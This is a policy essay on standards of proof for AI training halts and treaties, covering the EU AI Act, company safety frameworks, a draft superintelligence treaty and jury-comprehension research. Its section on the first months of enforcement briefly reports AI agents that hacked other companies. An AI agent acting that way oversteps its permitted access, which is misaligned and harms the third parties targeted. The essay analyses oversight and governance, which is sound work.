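### Adapting the texts to a training halt

Paragraph 19 depends on a test that an honest state can usually pass, because inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a ledger. Most AI treaties would lack such a test. No developer can yet pass an equivalent one for a dangerous capability, so a literal inverted standard would amount to a ban.

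The inverted standard would work better for things inspectors can check. A clause might read, "Training shall pause if the inspectorate is not able to verify that it has tested the model in training and seen the complete training logs." An honest developer could satisfy that clause, and a developer would gain nothing by refusing access. Whether the model is dangerous would remain a separate question, with its own standard of proof.

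A snapback would be riskier for AI than it was for Iran. The E3 could cite measurements of Iran's enriched uranium by the IAEA, whose inspectors Iran had admitted to its plants. A government that believed a rival's model had crossed a capability threshold might have only intelligence reports and disputed benchmark scores, and it might also have a commercial motive for triggering the snapback. The treaty could require "reasonable grounds to believe" that the threshold had been crossed, and let a small standing panel review those grounds within 30 days while a pause was in force.

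That panel should also be able to decide whether the notifying government was entitled to complain and had followed the required steps, the main points in dispute over Iran. Russia and China might have rejected a ruling against them anyway, but they would have had to explain why a panel they had agreed to was wrong. The parties would need to appoint the panel and the monitors when the treaty enters into force, with funding that no single government can later block.

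## What AI laws, company rules and draft treaties say about proof

AI has no test as reliable as weighing uranium, but legislators, developers and treaty drafters have still had to choose words for how sure someone must be. The EU AI Act has the most detailed wording. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) since 2 August 2026.

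### The EU AI Act, from presumption to recall

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the Commission's online edition of the Act, *Article 51* gives a model this status if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. Applying this capability trigger from scratch to every large model would mean constant arguments about test results, so the article adds a rebuttable presumption. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as having high-impact capabilities, but its provider may argue that it is an exception.

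*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company that uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that performs no better than others trained with a tenth as much can submit its test results. If the results are mixed, the model will probably still be classified as having systemic risk, because the provider has the burden of proof.

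The Act does not specify how much substantiation is enough. The word "exceptionally" suggests that few providers should succeed, but that is more a prediction about outcomes than a standard of proof. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds that providers must base their case on the model's capabilities, so strong safeguards on a capable model would apparently not be enough. Placing the burden on the provider is reasonable because the provider knows the model best, and if the model were wrongly classified, the provider would have to do extra testing and reporting but would not lose the model.

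The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The Act lists criteria for this decision but sets no standard of proof. The provider may later request a reassessment if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. It must wait six months before the first request and another six months after each refusal. This is a rare example of a written rule for lifting an AI restriction, but it would be harsh in a treaty that halts training. A developer could not rely on a sound objection to the original evidence, because the objection would not be new. Work on a harmless model would also stop for at least six months.

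Article 90 also allows a panel of independent scientists to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on the basis of suspicion. The panel needs only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for systemic risk. General unease about a new model would not be concrete enough, but a single unrepeated test in which the model gave a novice a working production step might be.

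The Commission's implementing regulation adds a voting rule. According to the unofficial copy on Springlex (2025), an alert should require at least a simple majority of the panel's members, because it could have serious implications for the provider. The Act therefore combines a low standard of proof with a moderate voting rule, so a minority of scientists could not issue an alert even with strong evidence.

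The Commission can investigate with or without an alert. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after an alert, and sets no minimum level of suspicion. The Office may also evaluate a model to check compliance if the provider's information is insufficient. It can request access to the model and its source code, and a provider that refuses faces a fine. The Act does not treat the refusal as evidence about the model, whereas under paragraph 19 of the nuclear safeguards text a refusal can help justify action.

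Under *Article 93*, which contains the strongest measures, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. A concern is less than a finding, so the Commission needs evidence from its own evaluation but doesn't have to establish that the model is dangerous. High scores on computer-based biology tests might well substantiate a concern that a model could help someone make biological weapons, even if no laboratory trial had confirmed it.

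The next item on the same list allows the Commission to ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It contains no wording about evidence, and its only condition is the one that applies to the whole article, that the request be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the Commission can ask for a recall without the evaluation and substantiated concern it needs before asking for better safeguards.

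The Bashir appeal, in which the International Criminal Court's judges compared the phrases within one treaty, gives that reading some support. The legislators required a substantiated concern for a milder measure and could have done the same for a recall. But it would be odd to require less evidence for a harsher measure, and a provider could argue that such a recall is not "appropriate". A court might then infer a threshold from the severity of the measure, as the International Court of Justice did for freezing funds. AI treaty drafters who copy this series of escalating measures should give the harshest one its own standard of proof.

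Many cases may end before anyone applies these phrases. If a provider in talks with the AI Office offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported a more serious case, in which the Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other companies. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the two developers' replies, and that formal investigations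 could open that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

The companies disclosed the incidents themselves, so proof may not be the main difficulty. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, and that some argue its research exemption covers this kind of testing. In the similar dispute over the Iran snapback, the facts were fairly clear and the parties argued about who was entitled to act on them.

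The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel first met in person on 23 November. Neither the panel nor the Commission appears to have announced a qualified alert. The Commission also does not appear to have publicly applied "serious and substantiated concern" to any model, so nobody outside it can yet know how much evidence the phrase requires.

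The argument about research also matters for a training halt. Article 93's strongest measure is to withdraw a model from the market, but a halt would have to apply during training, when there may be no product to withdraw.

### Company rules and the capability nobody can rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model could help with weapons. These safeguards were filters against weapons-related help and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for every earlier model, and it ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4.

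Under its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. The policy did not give a probability for "sufficiently".

The limits of easy tests help explain why a developer would use such a standard. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Once a model passes all the easy tests, its developer can no longer cite them as evidence that it is safe, but they don't prove that it is dangerous.

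Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Automated tests indicate whether a model may have reached that level, and more detailed studies check the result. A literal reading suggests that OpenAI must find that a model can give this help before classing it as High. OpenAI applied a lower standard of proof in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High as a precaution.

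The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels and uses lower alert thresholds to warn that a model may reach one before the next round of tests. The gap between the two is similar to the guard band that a precautionary rule needs below its limit. It has to cover the model's improvement between tests as well as measurement error, so a company that tests less often needs a wider gap.

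Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their approach in 2026. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, published in February, gives a larger role to regular risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how much risk its models pose. Anthropic said its models had passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that these results were not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high either.

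In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. A developer can combine test results with evidence about safeguards in a safety case, so a capable model could still pass, but someone must decide how convincing the argument has to be.

The companies' low standards make sense for mild measures. If unnecessary safeguards do one-fiftieth as much harm as missing a real capability, they are justified under the expected-cost formula when the probability of the capability is about 2%. An unnecessary training halt does far more harm than an unnecessary filter on biology questions, so company practice is weak support for a treaty that halts training whenever nobody can rule out a capability. To justify a halt at the same probability, the drafters would have to show that missing a capability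 is about 50 times as harmful as halting training unnecessarily.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, published a full treaty text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor AI training and computer chips under an Executive Council of governments. The text uses a different phrase for the required evidence at almost every stage.

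| Article | What the evidence must show | Who decides | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Development is unauthorised and breaks the training limits | No separate decision on intent | The text "assumed" the aim of creating superintelligence |
| IV | Monitoring "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | Technical body | It may pause one training run or a whole class of them |
| VII | Verification methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" | Technical body | The operator must switch off the hardware |
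| X | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Executive Council | A short-notice inspection |
| XI | The Council "determines" that there was a violation | Executive Council | More monitoring, loss of hardware or a call for sanctions |
| XII | "Credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence, under way or imminent | Any member government | Protective action, including military force as a last resort |

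None of the 20 definitions in Article II explains any of these phrases, though one specifies the speed of a reference chip as 989 trillion operations a second.

Under the assumption in Article II, inspectors would need to establish only that the training was unauthorised and broke the limits. They would not have to infer intent from conduct, the problem that divided the judges in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. A laboratory that secretly trained an enormous medical model would be in the same position as one trying to build superintelligence, and unlike a provider under the EU Act, it would have no stated right to rebut the assumption. It could have avoided this by first asking the technical body, which can authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine.

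Article IV has a capability trigger but sets no threshold for it. "Indicates" suggests a low standard of proof, but "worrisome" does not specify what the monitoring must indicate. A model that answers difficult virology questions might worry one official and not another. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal account from May 2026, says the technical body can pause a run if it is "alarmed by its findings", which makes the test sound even more subjective.

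Some sign of danger is needed to start the pause, but it then continues until the technical body deems it safe to resume, so the inverted standard applies to restarting. The draft also lets the head of the technical body make urgent changes to the compute limits, which lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. The same rule would suit the pause, which has no expiry date.

A parallel version of the MIRI draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, assigns the finding to a different body but keeps the word "worrisome". Its Article IV allows a developer to start a monitored training run if the agency has not responded within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period. The MIRI draft requires written approval from inspectors before such a run can start, and does not oblige them to give evidence for a refusal. If the agency determines that a declared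 run broke the treaty, the parallel version also requires it to give all the parties enough information to judge for themselves. This partly makes up for the missing standard of proof, because governments could see how strong the evidence was.

Article VII resembles paragraph 19 of the nuclear safeguards text, except that the operator *must* switch off the hardware. An honest operator should usually pass verification, because inspectors can measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, and training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. But the clause concerns the quality of the verification methods, so a cooperative operator could have to switch off its hardware because the inspectors' tools were outdated.

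"Credible information" in Article X closely matches the threshold for opening an investigation in the terrorism financing case. The draft separately limits the burden of these inspections by capping them at 20 per country a year.

### Force on credible evidence

Article XII allows cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. It requires only "credible evidence", which sounds hardly stronger than the "credible information" needed for an inspection. In ordinary use, credible evidence is evidence that a reasonable person could believe, even if it does not make the fact more likely than not. A tribunal might decide that "evidence" sets a higher standard than "information", but the draft contains no phrase such as "clear and convincing" to show how much higher.

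Article II makes the standard easier to meet. A government would need credible evidence of an unauthorised training run above the limit, but not of the aim, which the treaty would supply. It could act without waiting for the Executive Council to determine that anyone had broken the treaty, although the Council must make that determination before calling for sanctions under Article XI.

The drafters set a low standard of proof because they consider even one superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and under the expected-cost formula a harm that large can justify acting on a small probability. But a strike may kill people and start a war, possibly a nuclear one, so a mistaken strike could also do enormous harm. If governments attacked whenever they were 10% sure that a project was breaking the rules, and every case were exactly that uncertain, nine in ten attacks would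 hit a project that was not breaking them.

The draft does restrict force in other ways. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies governments must first try measures such as sanctions. An accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The drafters hope disputes will move quickly enough for governments to wait for a ruling, but the draft does not require the accuser to wait.

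A government that uses force must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, but not its evidence. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and may respond if it was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, but weak evidence is not a separate ground for a response. A better clause would require the government to have clear and convincing evidence for using force outside a defined emergency, and to show that evidence to the Council.

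### Why the draft counts compute

The drafters preferred capability limits but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A rule that prohibits a training run needs a fact that inspectors can check before the run begins, such as the planned amount of compute. The drafters also cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, as an example of how numbers prevent arguments over what qualitative words mean.

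They set the main limit at 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They expected models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and wanted to leave some room for algorithms to improve. That room works like a guard band, keeping the limit below the level where they expected danger. The counting rule is also cautious, since the higher total applies if two ways of counting operations give different results.

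The draft's reason for using compute no longer applies once training has begun, because inspectors can then test saved copies of the unfinished model. Article IV allows them to act on what they find. The draft therefore uses compute to decide which runs may start and capability to decide which may continue, but only the compute rules are worded precisely.

### Other treaty proposals

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues proposed in March 2025, has a gap between its two tests. Government safety institutes "should be convinced" that a model above a compute threshold does not pose an unacceptable risk. If they "determine" that it does, governments should ensure that its developer pauses work. An institute that thinks a model is 60% likely to be safe might be neither convinced that the risk is acceptable nor ready to determine that it is unacceptable. The proposal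 does not specify what happens in that case, and with today's evidence many models could fall into the gap. Requiring a pause unless the institutes are convinced would close the gap, but it would also mean adopting the inverted standard.

The same proposal would let institutes demand safety cases that prove risks are below a quantified level. It cites the US nuclear regulator's target for reactors, a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year. Such a target sets the acceptable risk, but not how sure the regulator must be that it has been met. A developer's best estimate might be one in 20,000 while its uncertainty range runs up to one in 1,000. The treaty would still need to specify whether the best estimate or the top of the range must meet the target.

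Other proposals in their review are no more precise about how much certainty they require. PauseAI, a campaign group, would regulate models whose capabilities "are expected to exceed GPT-4", although it concedes that capabilities are hard to predict. Current models exceed GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so easily that the forecast would rarely be in doubt. A framework convention proposed by Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until "adequate" safety and control mechanisms are available. The review describes no standard of proof for deciding that a risk is unacceptable or that the mechanisms are adequate.

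### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government has stopped the use of leading AI models without a published standard of proof. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) discusses the order alongside the withdrawal and describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

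The government does not appear to have published an evidentiary standard for the withdrawal. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

The episode is a serious argument for leaving the standard open. The government acted without waiting for a tribunal to weigh the evidence, and the interruption was short. A written standard might have invited litigation or put pressure on officials to disclose intelligence. But the government had legal power over Anthropic, an American company, and a treaty body would have no comparable power over a sovereign state. A government that had to halt its own developers at a foreign panel's request would want to know what the panel had found and how sure it was.

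Outsiders also cannot judge whether the evidence on 12 June was strong enough, or what had to change before the models could return. The EU Act requires more openness for a much smaller step. Under Article 92, the Commission must give the provider its reasons even when it is only asking for access to a model.

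## Does a written standard make findings more predictable?

The argument for writing a standard of proof into a treaty has three premises:

1. Governments and developers can plan, because they know in advance how sure the panel must be before it orders a halt.
2. An appeal body can correct a panel that demands too much certainty or too little.
3. Panels treat like cases alike, so the same test results lead to the same finding whoever built the model.

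All three depend on different people reading the same standard in roughly the same way. Psychologists have tested that assumption many times, and it often fails.

### When it pays to decide in advance

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes laws by whether their content is decided before or after people act. In his terms, a speed limit of 60 is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set out. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable after the crash. "Standard" has a different meaning in "standard of proof". A treaty that requires proof on the balance of probabilities contains a rule in Kaplow's sense, and one that lets the panel adjust the required certainty to the gravity of the case contains a standard.

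A precise rule usually costs more to write than a general standard but less to interpret and apply, so the choice depends on how often the question will come up. Suppose governments need an extra $20 million of negotiation to agree on a standard of proof, and the agreed wording saves $1 million in legal argument and wasted preparation for each model the treaty covers. The savings match the cost of negotiation after 20 models. If the treaty will cover only three models, or if each model raises a question the drafters didn't foresee, the governments would do better to leave the matter to the panel.

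The relevant number is how many models the clause covers, which may far exceed the number of disputes. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires before they act. A clause that produced one dispute in ten years could still have influenced hundreds of decisions about whether to continue a training run.

With each major model, Anthropic and OpenAI must decide again how sure they need to be that it has crossed a capability threshold. The evidence changes much faster than that question does, and a benchmark that most models fail this year may be too easy next year. Kaplow's reasoning supports fixing the required degree of certainty in the treaty and choosing the tests later.

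The best argument against a written standard is that the drafters have to guess how harmful each kind of mistake will be. If they choose 50%, they are treating a missed halt and a needless halt as equally bad. Better vaccines might later make a missed halt less harmful, or a halt might turn out to harm a country far more than expected. A panel with discretion could adjust its standard in response, but a standard written into the treaty would still be 50%.

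But a rule does not have to be simple. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. Drafters could require a probability of 20% for a 30-day pause, 50% for an extension and 75% for an order to delete the model. That would be gravity scaling too, but the parties would have agreed on the scale before anyone knew whose model was at stake.

### How people read the words

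Kagehiro and Stanton (1985) asked students to decide mock trials under different standards of proof. According to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), which reviews such experiments, changing the legal definition of the standard had no effect on the students' verdicts. But when the researchers expressed the standard as 51%, 71% or 91%, the students found against the defendant less often as the figure rose.

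A later review, *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, also concludes that numbers work but legal phrases alone do not. It adds that combining a phrase with a number works too. Its explanation is that a number has a known place on a scale from 0 to 100, so someone who hears "71%" knows roughly how much doubt is still acceptable, while someone who hears "clear and convincing" does not.

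Other experiments complicate this. In 1976 Kerr and colleagues found that the definition of reasonable doubt affected the verdicts of 645 students, but the students understood the concept poorly and interpreted it so differently that more juries failed to agree. Numerical definitions also have limits. *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) tested whether adding "51%" to the phrase "more probable than not" would help 67 law students decide a mock civil case in which statistical evidence put the probability of liability at 70%, 51% or 50.01%. The paper concluded that such statistical evidence "still defies correct liability assignment".

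The largest recent experiment is more favorable to legal phrases. Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025), in *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, gave each of 5,468 people one short scenario with evidence of a stated strength. Participants decided, for example, whether a man had committed a crime or whether a patient had a disease. Only some received an instruction on the standard of proof. The researchers calculated how strong the evidence had to be for participants to be more likely to answer yes than no.

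| Instruction | Legal scenarios | Other scenarios, such as medicine and science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 36% |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 61% | 52% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 83% | 66% |

The instructions moved people in the right direction, but in the legal scenarios participants applied the civil standard about ten points too strictly. They also applied the criminal standard more loosely than the 90% lawyers usually have in mind. The setting mattered almost as much as the instruction. A panel that thinks of itself as a court may therefore demand more evidence than one that thinks of itself as a technical committee, even if both apply the same clause. If the treaty uses the balance of probabilities, the committee would probably come closer to what the drafters meant.

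Hartsough and colleagues also told some participants the consequence of a yes, such as one year or ten years in prison. Its severity made almost no difference to how much evidence they required. If that is also true of panel members, an instruction to "bear in mind the seriousness" of a case might not change much. The experiment is weak evidence about experts, though. Each participant saw only one level of severity per scenario, while members of a standing panel could compare cases, and judges who practise gravity scaling do so under a legal doctrine that requires it.

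Climate scientists have tried to solve the problem with a table of definitions. In the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "likely" means above 66%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences based on the report and give a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability each term was meant to convey.

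Only 3% of readers who saw no definitions gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could open a table of definitions whenever they wanted. Readers' ranges for every term tended towards the middle of the scale. Budescu and colleagues say that such words create an "illusion of communication" because people assume everyone else understands the words as they do. Readers did better when the range appeared beside the term in the sentence. Later results from 24 countries and 17 languages showed the same pattern, which is relevant to a treaty with several official languages.

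Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tried a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's probability range overlapped with the official definition. The average overlap was 32% without definitions and 66% with numbers in brackets after the term. Putting the definitions in a linked table or in a note that appeared under the cursor did not substantially improve the overlap, perhaps because people do not look at them. Wintle and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which readers opened the linked table only one time in eight.

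Experts can also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports the numbers that 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave when asked to quantify common terms. Their figures for "likely" ranged from 8 to 64 out of 100, and those for "possible" from 2 to 50.

"Possible" is a particularly bad word for a treaty. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions and compared their answers with earlier results from people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but disagreed most about "possible", which they put at 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. People tend to split between figures near zero and near 50%. A clause that stops training if serious help is "possible" could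 mean very different things to two members of the same panel, and to any model they used to summarise the evidence.

Negative wording may also influence what a panel thinks about. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* explains that people who read that a flood is "unlikely" tend to think of reasons it will not happen. Panel members who read that a model is "unlikely" to help with a weapon might similarly think first of reasons it is safe, even if the testers meant a 28% chance.

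Most of these readers were interpreting someone else's forecast, whereas a panel has to apply a threshold. But a panel also has to interpret the inspectors' reports, and governments have to interpret its decision. Testers should therefore report probabilities as numbers, and the treaty should put a number directly after its legal phrase, as in "clear and convincing evidence (a probability of at least 75%)". Expert bodies already do something similar. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adapts the climate panel's scale and warns that verbal expressions alone can cause significant misunderstanding.

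### One test, six clauses

An invented example shows how much the wording can matter. Suppose a treaty requires a halt if a model's true ability on a biology test is above 50. The test has a standard error of 5.1 points, which is the typical gap between a model's score and its true ability.

Assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. Assume also that the panel starts with a flat prior, meaning that before the test it considers every level of ability equally plausible. The probability that the true ability is above 50 then depends only on how many standard errors separate the score from 50:

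- A score of 58 is 1.57 standard errors above 50, which gives a probability of about 94%.
- A score of 52 is 0.39 standard errors above, which gives about 65%.
- A score of 47 is 0.59 standard errors below, which gives about 28%.

The table shows the result of applying six clauses to these scores. In it, clear and convincing evidence means 75%, close to the 73.4% average among the 124 judges in the American survey. Reasonable grounds means 20%, which is more debatable. All the figures are illustrative.

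| Clause | When training stops | Score of 47 | Score of 52 | Score of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with gravity scaling | When the panel is as sure as it thinks it should be | Either result | Either result | Either result |
| Reasonable grounds | Probability of at least 20% | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| Balance of probabilities | Probability above 50% | No halt | Halt | Halt |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Probability of at least 75% | No halt | No halt | Halt |
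| 95% guard band | Score above 58.4 | No halt | No halt | No halt |
| Inverted "cannot rule out" rule | Unless the upper bound is 50 or lower | Halt | Halt | Halt |

As in the anti-doping rules, the guard band is 1.645 times the standard error, which comes to 8.4 points here. A model that scores 58 falls less than half a point short of the 58.4 needed to stop training, so training continues even though the panel is 94% sure that the model is over the limit of 50. The inverted rule adds the same 8.4 points to the score to get an upper bound. A score of 47 gives an upper bound of 55.4, so the panel cannot rule out a true ability above 50, and training stops even though the model is probably under the limit. A developer would need a score of 41.6 or lower to avoid a halt.

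If the treaty states no standard of proof, a panel could either stop a model or let it continue at any score between about 45.7 and 58.4, which includes all three scores. One panel might decide that a finding about weapons is grave enough to need fully conclusive evidence, read that as 95%, and let the model with a score of 58 continue. Another might regard a halt as a precaution, ask only for reasonable grounds, and stop the model with a score of 47. Neither panel would have violated the treaty, even though the model that was stopped looks less dangerous than the one that continued.

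A legal phrase narrows that range but does not eliminate it. The next table converts the judges' answers from *Legal Standards By The Numbers* into scores on the invented test. The ranges extend one standard deviation either side of the average, so they would cover about two-thirds of judges if the answers were normally distributed.

| Phrase in the survey | Average reading | Typical range of readings | Score needed for a halt |
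|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | 42.1% | 19.6% to 64.6% | 45.6 to 51.9 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 49.0% to 59.8% | 49.9 to 51.3 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 62.8% to 84.0% | 51.7 to 55.1 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 83.1% to 97.1% | 54.9 to 59.7 |

The balance of probabilities is easily the most predictable phrase. Most judges would disagree only about models that score within a point or so of the trigger. Suspicion is the least predictable. A judge who reads it as 20% would stop the model that scored 47, but one who takes the average reading of 42% would not.

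The surveyed judges also put "probable cause", which the US Supreme Court describes as a reasonable ground for belief, at 49.7% on average. This is almost the same as their figure for the balance of probabilities, although probable cause is legally a lower standard. If a treaty panel read "reasonable grounds to believe" in the same way, a clause that the drafters meant as a low trigger would require about as much proof as an ordinary civil claim. A number is therefore most useful beside the lowest standard in the treaty.

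Even a numerical standard doesn't fully determine the finding, because the probability depends on what the panel believed before the test. Suppose earlier results lead the panel to expect models of this kind to have a true ability of around 45, with a standard deviation of 5. After a score of 58, its probability that the model is over the line is about 65%, compared with 94% under the flat prior. The balance of probabilities would still produce a halt, but a 75% standard would not. The guard band and the inverted rule avoid this problem because anyone can apply them with only the score and the standard error. They are the most predictable clauses in the example, but also the most likely to produce a result that the panel thinks is wrong.

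Test results also vary by chance, even when the rule is predictable. If a model's true ability is 52, it will score above 50 about 65% of the time, and two separate tests of it will fall on opposite sides of the line about 45% of the time. More testing can reduce this variation, whatever the wording of the rule. The average of four independent tests has half the standard error of a single test, which lowers the guard-band limit from 58.4 to 54.2. An average of 58 would then lead to a halt.

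A written standard still helps a developer plan. Suppose a cautious company wants no more than a 5% risk that one test will stop its training run. Under the balance of probabilities, it can let the model's true ability rise to about 41.6. If the treaty specifies no standard and the company fears that the panel will apply a 20% standard, it has to stop at about 37.3. The company then gives up more than four points of ability, even if the panel would never have applied the lower standard.

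### Correcting the panel

The Bashir appeal, which was decided on the wording of the Rome Statute, is the best evidence that a written standard helps an appeal body. If a treaty doesn't state a standard, the appeal body first has to decide what the standard should have been, and the losing side can reasonably complain that nobody could have known it in advance.

A written standard helps only with mistakes about the standard itself, not with disagreements about the evidence like the one in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. A panel can also quote the correct standard and apply a stricter one. If it writes only that the evidence "does not persuade us on the balance of probabilities", an appeal body cannot easily tell whether the members were 40% or 80% sure.

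An American robbery case shows how a number can reveal such a problem. The only evidence against a boy was that a woman had picked him out from photographs. She rated her certainty as "seven or eight" on a scale of one to ten, and the trial court found him guilty. In 2004 the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding, two to one. The majority relied partly on an earlier survey of judges and reasoned that very few judges, if any, would accept 80% as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify that standard "a search for fool's gold".

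He had a point, because the witness's confidence in her memory was not the same as the probability that the boy was guilty. People are also bad at judging small differences in probability, and nobody can say whether they are 74% or 76% sure that a model is dangerous. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner similarly doubted that numerical probabilities would help juries. Both objections are weaker for a capability panel, which would work with test scores and error estimates from the start and give written reasons.

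A treaty could therefore require each panel member to record a probability and the main reasons for it. If the clause required more than 50% and the median was 65%, a refusal to order a halt would be an obvious error. If the members' figures ranged from 20% to 90%, governments would learn that the members disagreed about the evidence and that a clearer standard would not have resolved the disagreement.

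A treaty that states no standard of proof could become more predictable as decisions accumulated. Lawyers in a genocide case, for example, now expect the International Court of Justice to require fully conclusive evidence. But precedent takes time to develop, and the earliest findings under an AI treaty might be among the most important. Governments would also have to accept that the first one or two cases, with their peculiarities, would determine what everyone else had to prove.

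### If the capability itself is vague

The main objection to a written standard of proof is that a precise threshold is little use if the clause is unclear about what must be proved. A clause might require a 75% probability that a model can give "serious help" with a weapon. If one panel member thinks serious help means saving an expert a week and another thinks it means enabling a novice to succeed, the 75% threshold will not resolve their disagreement.

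In the invented test, a model that scores 52 has about a 65% probability of being over the line if the line is at 50, about 92% if it is at 45, and about 28% if it is at 55. A five-point disagreement about what counts as serious help can therefore matter more than the choice between the balance of probabilities and clear and convincing evidence.

The drafters can reply by setting the standard of proof in the article and using particular tests to define serious help in an annex. The article would read: "Training shall pause if the panel finds a probability of more than 50% that a model has a capability defined in Annex A." The annex would specify which tools the model may use, how long the testers have, how many times they repeat each test, what score marks the threshold and how to estimate the standard error. It could also remove the problem with the prior by stating what the panel should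 assume before it sees the results.

This fits Kaplow's reasoning because the treaty settles the question that keeps recurring and leaves the one whose answer will change to be decided later. A technical committee could replace an outdated test without another round of ratification.

The number for the standard of proof should stay in the article, next to the legal phrase. The experiments suggest that many readers will never open a separate table of definitions. Governments that must obey a halt will also want to know that a committee cannot lower the required certainty from 50% to 20% by revising an annex.

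An annex still leaves some vagueness. Its drafters have to decide what score on which test amounts to serious help. Some dangerous models will also have capabilities that no listed test covers. For those models, the panel would have to apply the article's wording directly, and its findings would be harder to predict.

Even then, the fixed standard has some value. Suppose a panel declines to order a halt after applying a vague capability definition and an unstated standard of proof. Governments cannot tell whether it thought the model's help was too minor or the evidence too weak. If the treaty sets the standard at "more than 50%" and the panel records its probabilities, governments can tell which it was, and therefore whether to rewrite the definition of serious help or pay for a better trial.

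## How each choice can be manipulated

A developer that can predict how a panel will decide can plan around the decision, and so can a government that wants to halt a rival. If the treaty leaves the standard of proof open, the panel's decisions are harder to predict, but its members have more freedom to reach the result they prefer.

### The developer under test

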